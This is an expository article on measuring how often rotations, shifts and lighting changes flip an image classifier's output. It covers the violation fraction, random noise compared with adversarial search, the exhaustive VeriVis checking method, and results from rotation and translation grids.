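# Measuring how many rotations, shifts and lighting changes flip a neural network's output

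## What is measured, and why volume misleads in pixel space

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. A slight turn of the camera, a change in the light or a faint pattern of noise can change the label even though a person would still see the same object. Robustness is the output's resistance to changes like these, and researchers score it in several ways.

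The most common score measures the worst case. Each pixel value in an image may change by at most a small number ε. The resulting images fill a box around the original, called the pixel box, and the network passes only if no image in the box changes its output. An adversary is a person or an algorithm that deliberately searches the box for an image that changes the output, and such an image is called an adversarial example. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, which is resistance to unintended damage such as blur, rain or transmission errors. One standard it reviews, DIN SPEC 92001-2, classifies rotation and translation under corruption, as "spatial robustness".

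A worst-case score is pass or fail for each image. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a defence that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every image. Its worst-case accuracy would still be 0%, the same as with no defence. An alternative is to report the fraction of allowed changes that break the output. This fraction depends heavily on whether one counts all the images in the pixel box or the settings of a transformation, such as the angles of a rotation. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so its pixel box has 3,072 dimensions, whereas a rotation has only one.

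### The violation fraction

Write T(x, θ) for the image that a transformation produces from the image x at the setting θ, where θ is one number or a few: an angle, say, or a pair of shifts. Let Θ be the parameter range, meaning the set of allowed settings, and let f(x) be the class that the network predicts. A setting is a violation if the output there breaks the stated requirement, which in the usual case means that f(T(x, θ)) differs from f(x). The violation fraction of x is the weight of the violations divided by the weight of the whole range:

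V(x) = μ({θ in Θ : f(T(x, θ)) ≠ f(x)}) / μ(Θ)

Here μ is the weighting, which sets how much each part of the range counts. For example, suppose rotations from −30 to 30 degrees are weighted uniformly. If the output changes at every angle above 21 degrees and at no other, V is 9/60, or 15%. The average of V over a set of test images is the mean violation fraction.

This definition does not require a low dimension. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), Webb and colleagues introduced the probabilistic framework in 2018. The paper writes the quantity as an integral over a density of perturbed images, counting every point where some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Pixel noise and rotation both fit that integral, with different densities. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and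 colleagues (2019) likewise treat the pixel box as a special case of a transformation, with one parameter per pixel value.

Even with a uniform weighting, V depends on which parameter is weighted uniformly. Suppose a network fails on every shrunken copy of an image and on no enlarged one, and the range runs from half size to double size. A uniform weighting on the scale factor gives V = 33%, because the factors from 0.5 to 1 make up a third of the interval from 0.5 to 2. A uniform weighting on the logarithm of the factor gives 50%. The choice of noise distribution also changes measured robustness. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness under random noise, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at a nominal noise radius of 0.12. The network kept its correct label on 47% of uniform noise draws, but on only 31% of Gaussian draws and 30% of Laplace draws.

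A changed output is also not the same as a wrong label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by whether they compare the prediction on the altered image with the prediction on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered image. All three comparisons agree if the network classified the original correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label.

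Both conditions mostly hold for faint pixel noise on an accurate network, but they hold less reliably for transformations. A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so the network should change its output, yet V counts that change as a violation. A network that labels a cat "dog" at every angle has V = 0. If a rotation instead corrects the mistake, V counts that rotation as a violation. Zhang and colleagues average only over images that the network classifies correctly before any transformation, arguing that keeping a wrong answer is not a meaningful kind of robustness. This does not help with the 6 and the 9, where the only fix is to limit rotations to a range that preserves the true label.

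### The transformations as formulas

Let (i, j) be a pixel's position measured from the centre of the image, and let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Transformation | Parameters | New value of the pixel at (i, j) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle α | old value at (i cos α − j sin α, j cos α + i sin α) |
| Translation | shifts u and v | old value at (i − u, j − v) |
| Scaling | factor s | old value at (i/s, j/s) |
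| Brightness | shift b | old value + b, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1 |
| Contrast | change c | (1 + c) × old value, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1 |

The rules for rotation, brightness and contrast come from Mohapatra and colleagues, who apply brightness and contrast together as (1 + c)x + b before clipping. *TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying robustness to transformations, uses typical ranges of up to 30 degrees either way for rotation, up to 30% for scaling and up to 40% for brightness shifts.

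For each pixel of the new picture, the geometric rules give the place in the old picture that its value comes from. That place usually falls between grid points, so the value has to be interpolated. Mohapatra and colleagues take a weighted average of the old pixels, giving each a weight of 1 minus its distance from that place, or zero if the distance exceeds 1. Halfway between two neighbours, this is their plain mean. This averaging blurs the picture. For example, shifting a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by half a pixel turns it flat grey. A violation at a small angle or fractional shift may therefore be due more to the blur than to the movement, and a different interpolation rule can give a different V. The same applies to the rule for filling the corners a rotation leaves empty, whether with black or with copies of the edge pixels.

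Clipping is needed because a pixel's value cannot exceed 1, which is white. If 0.3 is added to pixels at 0.8 and 0.9, both are clipped to 1 and the difference between them is lost. A brightness shift would otherwise move the image along a straight line in pixel space, but clipping bends the path each time another pixel reaches the limit.

### A wider box is almost entirely new

A box with d dimensions and half-width ε has volume (2ε)^d. Increasing ε by 10% multiplies the volume by 1.1^d, which is 1.33 in three dimensions and about 10^127 in 3,072 dimensions.

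Suppose the violations fill a fixed region inside the narrower box and there are none outside it. Widening the box from ε to 1.1ε then divides their share of its volume by 10^127, although the network and the images that fool it are the same. An image drawn uniformly from the wider box has a 10^−127 chance of lying in the narrower one, so the two fractions describe practically separate populations of images, and knowing one puts no limit on the other.

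With few parameters, a small change in the range has a limited effect on V. If a rotation range centred on zero grows by 10%, the old range still makes up 1/1.1, or 91%, of the new one, so a uniformly weighted V can change by at most 9 percentage points, whatever the network outputs in the added part. In three dimensions the corresponding limit is 25 points. The choice of range still matters, because V for rotations within 10 degrees may be very different from V for rotations within 90.

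How quickly a real network's violation fraction grows with the noise radius depends on where its decision boundaries lie. The growth can be slower than the volumes allow, but it is still fast for the standard network in *PRBench*. The share of uniform noise that leaves a correct label unchanged is 97.6% at radius 0.03, 76.2% at 0.08, 61.7% at 0.1 and 47.1% at 0.12. Widening the box by a fifth, from 0.1 to 0.12, raises the violation fraction from 38% to 53%.

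### Random noise misses what an adversary finds

The other fault is easiest to see in a classifier simple enough to solve by hand, with 3,072 weights all equal to 1. It adds up the pixel values and a constant to get a score, then outputs one class if the score is positive and the other if not. Suppose the image x has a score of 0.1 × 3,072 × ε = 307.2ε.

An adversary can flip the class by lowering every pixel by slightly more than 0.1ε, just over a tenth of the budget, because the total then falls by slightly more than 307.2ε. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives the general formula for linear classifiers, in which the smallest change per pixel that flips the class is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

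Now replace the adversary with noise that moves each pixel independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. The movements mostly cancel. A single one has standard deviation ε/√3, so the sum of 3,072 of them has standard deviation ε√(3,072/3) = 32ε, and a flip requires a fall of 9.6 standard deviations. A Chernoff bound makes this exact. For any λ > 0, the probability that the sum falls by at least t is no more than exp(−λt) multiplied by the d-th power of the average of exp(λδ), where δ is the noise on one pixel. For uniform noise that average equals sinh(λε)/(λε), which never exceeds exp(λ²ε²/6). The best choice, λ = 3t/(dε²), gives

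P(flip) ≤ exp(−3t²/(2dε²)) = exp(−0.015 × 3,072) ≈ exp(−46) ≈ 10^−20

with t = 0.1dε. By volume this classifier is about as robust as anything could be, and an adversary defeats it with nine tenths of the budget unspent.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but they behave much like linear classifiers near a typical image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial noise, using linear and quadratic classifiers as examples. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then proved that if the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is flat enough, it is about √d times as far away in a random direction as in the closest direction, where d is the number of input dimensions. If an adversary can search a random subspace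 of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m). An adversary limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to see.

The prediction was checked on four image networks with 1,000 images each. For VGG-19, a large network for its time, the measured distance averaged 1.04 times the predicted one in subspaces with a hundredth of the full dimension. The worst average across all the tests was 1.10.

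Franceschi and colleagues extended the theory to uniform noise in the pixel box. Their factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It equals √d if all the weights have the same size and 1 if a single pixel carries all the weight, so the effect depends on how evenly the classifier relies on the pixels. The worked example is consistent with this result. Its noise must reach about 4.4ε before the class flips 1.5% of the time, which is 44 times the adversary's 0.1ε and of the same order as √3,072, or about 55. Their estimate also came close to the values measured at the same 1.5% level on VGG-19 with 200 photographs.

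Accuracy figures show the same gap just as clearly. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks under uniform noise and under attack, both within the same box of ε = 8/255. A standard network had 94.4% accuracy on clean images, 91.3% under noise and 1.3% under attack. The paper's own training method, built to make a network withstand most perturbations in the box, raised accuracy under noise to 93.8%, but accuracy under attack was 0.7%. A network trained against attacks had 84.2% accuracy under noise and 47.1% under attack. It ranks last of the three under noise, largely because it classifies fewer clean images correctly.

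When nobody is attacking the network, it is reasonable to measure how often it fails instead of its worst case. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events, and Zhang and colleagues consider the probability of failure more relevant in practice, since many applications need only keep the risk below some threshold. But these arguments support a failure rate measured over changes that actually occur, and independent noise on every pixel is a poor model of a tilted camera or a passing cloud.

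Requiring a classifier to keep its output on most of a ball's volume, such as 99%, is a weak demand in high dimensions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for a ball of radius ε in d dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off a fixed share of the volume lies at a distance of order ε/√d from the centre. For 3,072 dimensions and a share of 1%, that distance is about 0.042ε. A linear classifier can therefore keep its output on 99% of the ball with about 4% of the margin it would need for the whole ball. Robey and colleagues prove that in a simple Gaussian model the accuracy lost to this kind of robustness vanishes as d grows. They present this as an advantage, but it could equally be a sign that the requirement has become nearly empty.

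Higher image resolution seems to make networks easier to attack. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and attacked networks at each size. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose, for both ordinary and hardened networks. They leave open whether geometry alone is the cause. Several well-known proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that each class spreads smoothly over pixel space, but real image classes turned out to be far more concentrated. The √d result does not depend on this assumption because it concerns a single image and the boundary near it.

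### One parameter in place of 3,072

A brightness change adds the same shift b to every pixel. If b is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the score of the earlier classifier, whose weights all equal 1, changes by 3,072b because the pixel changes don't cancel. The class flips whenever b is below −0.1ε, which covers 0.9ε of the 2ε range. The violation fraction is therefore 45%, although pixel noise almost never flips the class of the same image. Widening the brightness range by 10% raises the fraction only to 45.5%, while widening the pixel box by 10% raises the bound on the probability of a flip from noise about 3,000-fold.

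The two figures do not conflict, because the brightened images form a line through the pixel box, and a line has no volume there. Methods that treat the line as a full box can prove much less about the network. Mohapatra and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 network against lightness shifts, meaning they proved a range of shifts over which its output cannot change. When they enclosed the shifted images in a pixel box, the proved range averaged 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept lightness as a single parameter and split its range into pieces, they could prove 0.244. A grid search found actual failures at 0.263 on average.

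Suppose instead that half of the weights are −1 and the constant is adjusted so that the score of x is still 307.2ε. A brightness shift now adds b to the total 1,536 times and subtracts it 1,536 times, so the score doesn't change. V is therefore exactly zero for any range of brightness, ignoring clipping, which could break the cancellation by stopping some pixels before others. An adversary can still flip the class by lowering the pixels with weight 1 and raising those with weight −1, each by slightly more than 0.1ε, and the bound for random noise is still 10^−20.

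The low-dimensional fraction is therefore informative only about brightness. The √d theory is no substitute, because it applies to random directions and the brightness direction isn't random. Brightness points exactly along the original classifier's weights, so it can flip the output with as small a change as an adversary needs, but it is exactly perpendicular to the altered classifier's weights, so no change in brightness flips that classifier's output. V also doesn't determine the worst case within the range it covers. Even if only a small fraction of settings flip the output, anyone who can choose the setting can cause a failure, and on grids of rotations and shifts the average and worst case differ greatly.

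Volume misleads in pixel space even though the fractions are easy to estimate. Among N settings drawn independently according to the weighting, the share of violations has standard error √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true fraction. For a given p, this error does not depend on the dimension. Ten thousand random brightness shifts would estimate the 45% with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Ten thousand draws of pixel noise would almost certainly contain no violations, and the resulting estimate of zero would be correct to about twenty decimal places.

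Olivier and Raj report that the adversarial images in a Euclidean ball around x are far too rare to estimate by drawing random points and keeping the hits. If these images fill a fraction p of the ball, it takes about 1/p draws to hit one in any number of dimensions, so the obstacle is the small p. The sample size likewise limits how large a region the draws can miss. Olivier and Raj instead pick a random direction, let an attack search only within some angle of it, and record how wide the angle must be before the attack succeeds.

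## Checking every distinct image: VeriVis

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) checks every image that a transformation can produce, instead of sampling settings at random. Its program, VeriVis, relies on pixels having integer coordinates and integer colour values from 0 to 255. Two rotation angles that differ very slightly therefore give the same picture after rounding. A continuous range of angles yields only finitely many pictures, and a computer can run the network on all of them.

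VeriVis needs only the network's outputs. If every picture passes, VeriVis certifies the network for the whole range. Otherwise, it returns the pictures that failed.

### From a continuous range to a finite list

The list consists of critical parameter values in increasing order, chosen so that any setting between two neighbours gives the same image as one of the two.

For brightness, the integer shifts from −255 to 255 cover every case, whatever the image, because adding a shift b to integer pixel values and rounding gives the same picture as adding the nearest integer to b. Contrast multiplies each pixel value by a gain. A gain of m/n turns the value n into m, so at most 256 × 256 ratios are needed. For gains from 0.5 to 2, Pei and colleagues give 32,512 critical values, which is exactly the number of pairs (m, n) with m ≠ n and a ratio in this range. They therefore appear to count equal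 ratios such as 1/2 and 2/4 separately, and the number of different gains is nearer 20,000.

Rotation takes more work. As the angle α grows, the place in the old picture that a new pixel's value comes from travels along a circle around the image's centre. VeriVis rounds the place to the nearest pixel. The rounded position changes only when the circle crosses a line halfway between two columns or two rows. If the place starts at the pixel (i, j), at distance r = √(i² + j²) from the centre and in direction φ, the crossings are the solutions of

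r cos(φ + α) = k + 1/2 or r sin(φ + α) = k + 1/2

for integers k. The critical angles of the image are these solutions, pooled over all its pixels. Pei and colleagues write the angle to a crossing point (i′, j′) as an arccosine, with ij + i′j′ in the numerator. This must be a slip for ii′ + jj′.

The rotations of a three-by-three-pixel picture can be worked out by hand. The pixel at (1, 0) crosses halfway lines at 30 degrees, where sin α = 1/2, and at 60 degrees, where cos α = 1/2. The corner pixel at (1, 1) crosses them at 24.3 and 65.7 degrees. By symmetry, the other outer pixels cross at the same four angles, and the centre never moves. Apart from ties at those four angles, rotations between 0 and 90 degrees can produce only five pictures.

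The table gives the upper bounds that Pei and colleagues derived for an image of n pixels and the longest lists they report for 224×224-pixel images.

| Transformation | Range tested | Bound on the list grows as | Longest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | three kinds | constant | 3 |
| Brightness shift | −100 to 100 | constant | 200 |
| Contrast gain | 0.5 to 2 | constant | 32,512 |
| Average smoothing | window of 2 to 10 pixels | n | 9 |
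| Median smoothing, erosion, dilation | windows of up to 10, 5 and 5 pixels | n | 4 each |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | n | 400 |
| Covering part of the image with a fixed mask | every position | n | 33,856 |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | n² | 95,496 |
| Scaling | 0.99 to 1.01 | n² | 244,036 |
| Shear (slanting the image) | −0.01 to 0.01 | n³ | 250,000 |

Erosion replaces each pixel with the darkest value in a small window around it, and dilation replaces it with the brightest. The paper's introduction gives 95,496 rotations for an image 299 pixels wide, but in its detailed figures that number is for an image 224 pixels wide, and the number for 299 pixels is 225,552.

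The n² bound for rotation can be tightened. Nouvel and Rémila's *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations* studies the same critical angles and calls them "hinge angles". Three integers determine each angle: the two coordinates of the starting pixel and the number of the line that pixel crosses. In an image of radius m, all three are smaller than m in absolute value, so there are fewer than 8m³ hinge angles. This bound grows as n to the power 1.5 rather than n². The counts from VeriVis fit the tighter bound. Increasing the image width from 224 to 299 pixels lengthens the list 2.36-fold, while growth with the cube of the width would give 2.38 and growth with n² would give 3.17.

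### What the program found in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen vision systems. Six were classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Five were commercial image-recognition services, and four were networks that steer a car from camera images. A transformed image counted as a violation if a classifier's top label differed from its label for the original, or if a steering network's output moved by more than 0.1. Each reported count is an average over only ten images.

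Dividing the counts for the ImageNet classifiers by the longest possible lists gives these shares of violating pictures:

| Network | Rotation | Brightness | Shear |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 9.2% | 19.7% | 0.3% |
| VGG-19 | 26.5% | 21.2% | 24.6% |
| MobileNet | 12.0% | 11.6% | under 0.01% |
| Xception | 4.7% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 20.2% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.2% | 21.5% | 2.5% |

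Inception-v3, for example, failed on an average of 45,642.8 of at most 225,552 rotations and on 39 of 200 brightness shifts. Both shares are about 20%, although the counts differ more than a thousandfold.

The differences between networks are not very reliable. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design, yet their shear shares are 0.3% and 24.6%. Each average covers only ten images, so one image that fails at every setting adds ten percentage points.

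A count of failures also doesn't measure how bad each one is. One brightness change moved the steering output of Rambo, a top entry in a self-driving contest, from almost straight ahead to 25 degrees right. That counts the same as a steering change just over the threshold.

The commercial services charged about $0.001 per query, so checking 95,496 rotations of one image would have cost about $95. Pei and colleagues tested these services only on transformations that produce fewer distinct images. Microsoft's service changed its top label for an average of 100.5 of the 200 brightness shifts, and Clarifai's for an average of 25.4. These services use overlapping labels, such as "animal" and "mammal", so a switch between two correct labels counts as a violation.

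The paper's abstract reports that VeriVis verified about 31.7% of test images on average, meaning it found no violations for them. That figure matches the mean of just four results, all for one network, MobileNet, under median smoothing, erosion, dilation and reflection, on 100,000 images each. The four results range from 28.5% to 34.6%, and each image had to pass only three or four altered versions. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%, so many images that it could classify failed on at least one of these few versions. Pei and colleagues report that the share of verified images falls further for transformations that produce more altered versions.

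They also compared VeriVis with a search that follows the network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations for brightness changes. A gradient search is meant to find a failure rather than count them all, so the comparison mostly shows that such a search is a poor guide to the number of failures. Retraining VGG-16 on violating pictures reduced its average number of violations by up to 60.2%, again measured on ten images.

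### A share of pictures is not a share of angles

VeriVis counts the distinct images that cause violations, while the violation fraction V is the weighted share of settings that do. For brightness, the two give the same fraction under a uniform weighting, apart from half-steps at the ends of the range, because the critical shifts are evenly spaced. So 39 violations out of 200 images correspond to a V of about 19.5%.

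Critical angles are not evenly spaced. In the three-by-three example, the five pictures cover 24.3, 5.7, 30, 5.7 and 24.3 degrees of the quarter-turn. A network that fails only on the two 5.7-degree pictures fails on 40% of the pictures but 12.7% of the angles. A network that fails only on the middle picture fails on 20% of the pictures but 33% of the angles.

The unevenness remains in large images. In an image 299 pixels wide, the outermost rows and columns lie 149 pixels from the centre, so no pixel moves by half a pixel until the angle reaches about 0.19 degrees, and every smaller rotation returns the original picture. That picture takes up nearly 10% of the range from −2 to 2 degrees, yet it is one entry among 225,552. The outermost pixels then produce about 300 critical angles between 0.1919 and 0.1926 degrees. The 20.2% for Inception-v3 counts every entry equally, so the network's violation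 fraction for rotation could be well above or below that.

This is easy to fix because VeriVis already computes the critical angles. For each image, one can add up the lengths of the stretches of angles that produce failing pictures and divide by the length of the whole range. This gives V exactly for that image without running the network again, and it works for any other weighting of the angles too. Pei and colleagues report only counts of failing pictures.

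### Wider ranges and combined transformations

Widening the rotation range from 2 to 3 degrees either way raised the average number of violations for Dave-orig, one of the steering networks, from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1, a factor of 2.6. At 2 degrees, the list of distinct rotated images has at most 8,370 entries for this network's 100-pixel images. If the list grows roughly in proportion to the range, the share of violating images rises from 16% to about 29%, and more than half of the added images are violations. The paper's main results give 1,207 violations for the same network and the 2-degree range, so the averages are not very stable.

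Wide ranges take a long time to check. On a laptop with one graphics card, checking all rotations within 2 degrees took 714.5 seconds per image for VGG-19. At that speed, a range of 30 degrees either way, which is common in later work, would take about three hours per image.

For most transformations, including brightness shifts, the settings that caused violations showed no obvious pattern. Passing at two brightness shifts is therefore little evidence that the network passes at the shifts between them. If violations began at some threshold and continued from there, a few tests could locate the threshold. Average smoothing behaved this way on the image that Pei and colleagues plotted, where the network tended to fail whenever the window was larger than six pixels.

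VeriVis tests combined transformations by trying every pairing of settings from the separate lists. Pei and colleagues combined smoothing, brightness and translation on MobileNet and found more violations than the product of the separate counts. This doesn't establish their conclusion that combining transformations creates new kinds of failure, because the product is only the number of pairs in which both settings fail separately, and a pair can also fail because one of them does. MobileNet's averages were 3.7 violations among 9 smoothing windows and 23.2 among 200 brightness shifts, which multiply to about 86. If a pair failed only when at least one of its settings did, and always then, there would be 3.7 × 200 + 23.2 × 9 − 86, or about 863 violations. A combined count would have to exceed a figure like this one to show that the transformations interact.

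Pairing the lists can also miss pictures. *Combinatorial structure of rigid transformations in 2D digital images* (Ngo, Kenmochi and colleagues, 2013) reports that an image N pixels wide has on the order of N³ distinct results for rotations and N⁹ for rotations combined with shifts. There are only about N² whole-pixel shifts, so pairing them with the rotations covers about N⁵ cases. A shift of a third of a pixel may change nothing by itself, but after a rotation it can move many points past the halfway line between pixels. The paired list is complete only if the software rounds to whole pixels after the rotation and again after the shift.

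### Without nearest-pixel rounding

The finite list for rotation assumes that each new pixel copies the nearest old one. Bilinear interpolation instead takes a weighted average of the four nearest. Between neighbours with values 93 and 0, a shift of u pixels gives 93(1 − u), which varies continuously with u. Balunović, Baader and colleagues point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that the transformed images then form an uncountable set, so brute-force enumeration no longer works.

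Rounding the averages back to integers makes the set of distinct images finite again, but the set is larger and now depends on the original image. If a pixel's value moves between those of two neighbours that differ by ten grey levels, it changes ten times instead of once.

Software can add its own rounding. Pei and colleagues applied their transformations with OpenCV, an image-processing library. Its function for rotating and shifting images uses bilinear interpolation by default, according to hulo (2015), in *strange warpAffine precision issue*, so the guarantee for rotation requires changing that setting to nearest-pixel. The same user found that a shift of 0.01 pixels left an image exactly unchanged. In another forum thread, *How to increase warpPerspective Or warpAffine precision?*, a shift of 0.1 pixels changed a pixel value of 93 to 84.28125 instead of 83.7. The value fell by exactly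 93 × 3/32, as if the shift had been rounded to 3/32 of a pixel. This fits a user's account in *How does the “compressed form” of `cv::convertMaps` work?* that one of the library's formats stores fractions of a pixel in 5 bits, which allows 32 steps.

With that rounding, exhaustive checking would still be possible under bilinear interpolation. The halfway lines would be 32 times as dense, giving about 7 million critical angles within 2 degrees for a 299-pixel image. The check would take over six hours per image for VGG-19. But the certificate would apply only to pictures made by software that rounds this way. A tilted camera records the scene afresh, without copying or averaging the pixels of an earlier picture.

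The original method remains exact for whole-pixel shifts because they need no interpolation. *TSS* used VeriVis as a baseline for shifts of up to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and up to 100 on ImageNet. VeriVis certified 65.0% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 43.2% on ImageNet, while the paper's own method certified 80.8% and 50.0%. Because enumeration is exact, the gap must come from differences between the networks, not from a loose proof. *TSS* marks VeriVis as unable to handle rotation and scaling.

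The later paper *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction* (2023) makes exhaustive testing possible by training networks on intervals of pixel values instead of exact values. A pixel box then contains finitely many combinations of intervals, and testing them all shows whether the output can change. There can still be far too many to test. If 40 pixels can each fall into either of two intervals, there are about a trillion combinations.

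Most later work on continuous ranges gave up enumeration. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that the computation needed for exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters. Their tool, GeoRobust, assumes a limit on how fast the network's output can change with the setting. If the network passes a test by a wide margin, it must then also pass at nearby settings, so the tool concentrates its tests where a failure is still possible. It typically took a few seconds per image to find the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling for a ResNet-50. The tool estimates the limit from its tests, so its lower bound on the network's margin is also an estimate.

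Balunović and colleagues instead enclose each pixel's value between two straight lines. In their worked example, a pixel's value falls from about 0.98 to 0.44 as the rotation angle φ grows from 0.1 to 0.7 radians. They fit the lower line, 1.07 − 0.90φ, to five sampled angles. They then search the whole range for the largest amount by which the line exceeds the true value, and find 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by the sum of these, 0.10, gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, a valid lower bound at every angle in the range. A separate program then tries to prove that the network gives the same label to all images within such bounds. This succeeded for 87.8% of the correctly classified test images of handwritten digits, for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024)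 replaces each line with several connected segments and settles up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

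## Rotation and translation grids: average against worst case

Checking every rotation of up to 30 degrees either way together with every shift would take VeriVis far too long, so Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested an evenly spaced grid of settings instead. The shifts are up to about 10% of the image size horizontally and vertically, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. The grid combines 31 angles, 2 degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 settings. Bilinear interpolation supplies the new pixel values, and the empty corners become black.

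The table gives the share of test images that each network labelled correctly. "Augmented" networks were trained on images randomly rotated and shifted within the same range. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly at all 775 settings.

| Data and training | Clean | One random setting | Worst of 10 random settings | Gradient search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
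| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.33% | 98.78% | 95.79% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02% | 90.92% | 79.92% | 85.92% | 58.90% |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96% | 68.60% | 50.62% | 66.05% | 32.90% |

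Random accuracy is an average over both images and settings, so it reflects the mean violation fraction. The two don't match exactly, because Engstrom and colleagues compare each predicted label with the true one, and the network gets some images wrong before any transformation. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the mean violation fraction over the images it first got right is between 34% and 42%. It is 1 − 60.93/92.62, or 34%, if the images it first got wrong stay wrong at every setting, and 42% if they all become right at every setting. The same reasoning gives 5% to 6% for MNIST and a wider range of 17% to 48% for ImageNet, where the network starts with 24% of the images wrong. The lower end is more plausible, since rotating an image seldom corrects a mistake at every setting.

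Grid accuracy counts an image as wrong whether the network fails at one of the 775 settings or at 700. Of the images that the standard networks initially classified correctly, 74% on MNIST, 97% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet fail at one or more settings.

An image that the network classifies correctly at every grid point may still be misclassified between points. On ImageNet, neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart, and neighbouring rotations are 2 degrees apart, which moves the edge of a 299-pixel image by about 5 pixels. Adding points to a grid can lower the grid accuracy but never raise it, whereas random accuracy converges as the number of draws grows. Grid accuracies are therefore comparable only when the grids are the same. The standard ImageNet network has a grid accuracy of 60.42% on the 25 shifts alone, 44.98% on the 31 rotations alone and 31.42% on all 775 combinations.

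### How the violations are spread across images

The mean violation fraction equals the share of images with any violation multiplied by the average fraction among those images. For the standard MNIST network, the mean is 5% to 6% and the share is 74%, so an image with any violation fails on about 7% to 8% of settings on average. This estimate is slightly rough because the mean comes from random draws and the share comes from the grid.

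Engstrom and colleagues also counted the failing grid points for each image. Most images fail at only a few points, but a sizeable minority (about 10% of correctly classified images on MNIST) fail at 20% or more. The percentage of failing points gives extra weight to large shifts, because 16 of the 25 shift pairs lie on the edge of the allowed range. The edge would have no weight if the continuous range were weighted uniformly.

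The uneven spread also shows up in the attack with ten random settings. If a fraction v of the settings fool the network on an image, ten independent draws include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − v)^10

This is 10% for v = 1%, 40% for v = 5% and 89% for v = 20%. The attack needs only the network's answers to ten queries, not access to its weights.

If every CIFAR-10 image had the same chance of being classified correctly at a random setting, the share classified correctly in all ten draws would be 0.6093^10, or 0.7%. The measured share is 20.13%. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives 1%, while the measured share is 47.83%. Many images must therefore have violation fractions near zero, while others fail at most settings.

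"Most images have few violations" describes CIFAR-10 less well than the other two collections. At most 22% (20.13/92.62) of the images that the standard network first got right stayed correctly classified across ten draws. If half of those images had violation fractions below 8%, more than 22% would have stayed correctly classified, so the median fraction must be at least 8%.

Ten random draws produce 81% of the full grid's accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet, with about a seventy-fifth of the computation. They mostly miss images with small violation fractions, each of which barely affects the average but counts as a full error in the worst case.

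### Why gradient search fails, and why the bad angles are scattered

Gradient search works well on pixel noise. It follows the slope of the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. Engstrom and colleagues applied the same method to the rotation angle and the two shifts, starting from a random setting and taking 200 steps, each 1% of the range. These steps were enough to cross the whole range twice, so the search was not limited by how far it could move. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 62.69% under this search, slightly higher than under a single random setting.

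Plots of the loss over angle and shift show many low peaks, and the search climbs the nearest one and stops. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the search has no slope to follow. Having only three parameters probably makes the search more likely to get stuck on a low peak. A point is a peak only if the loss falls in every direction, which is much easier to meet with three parameters than with thousands.

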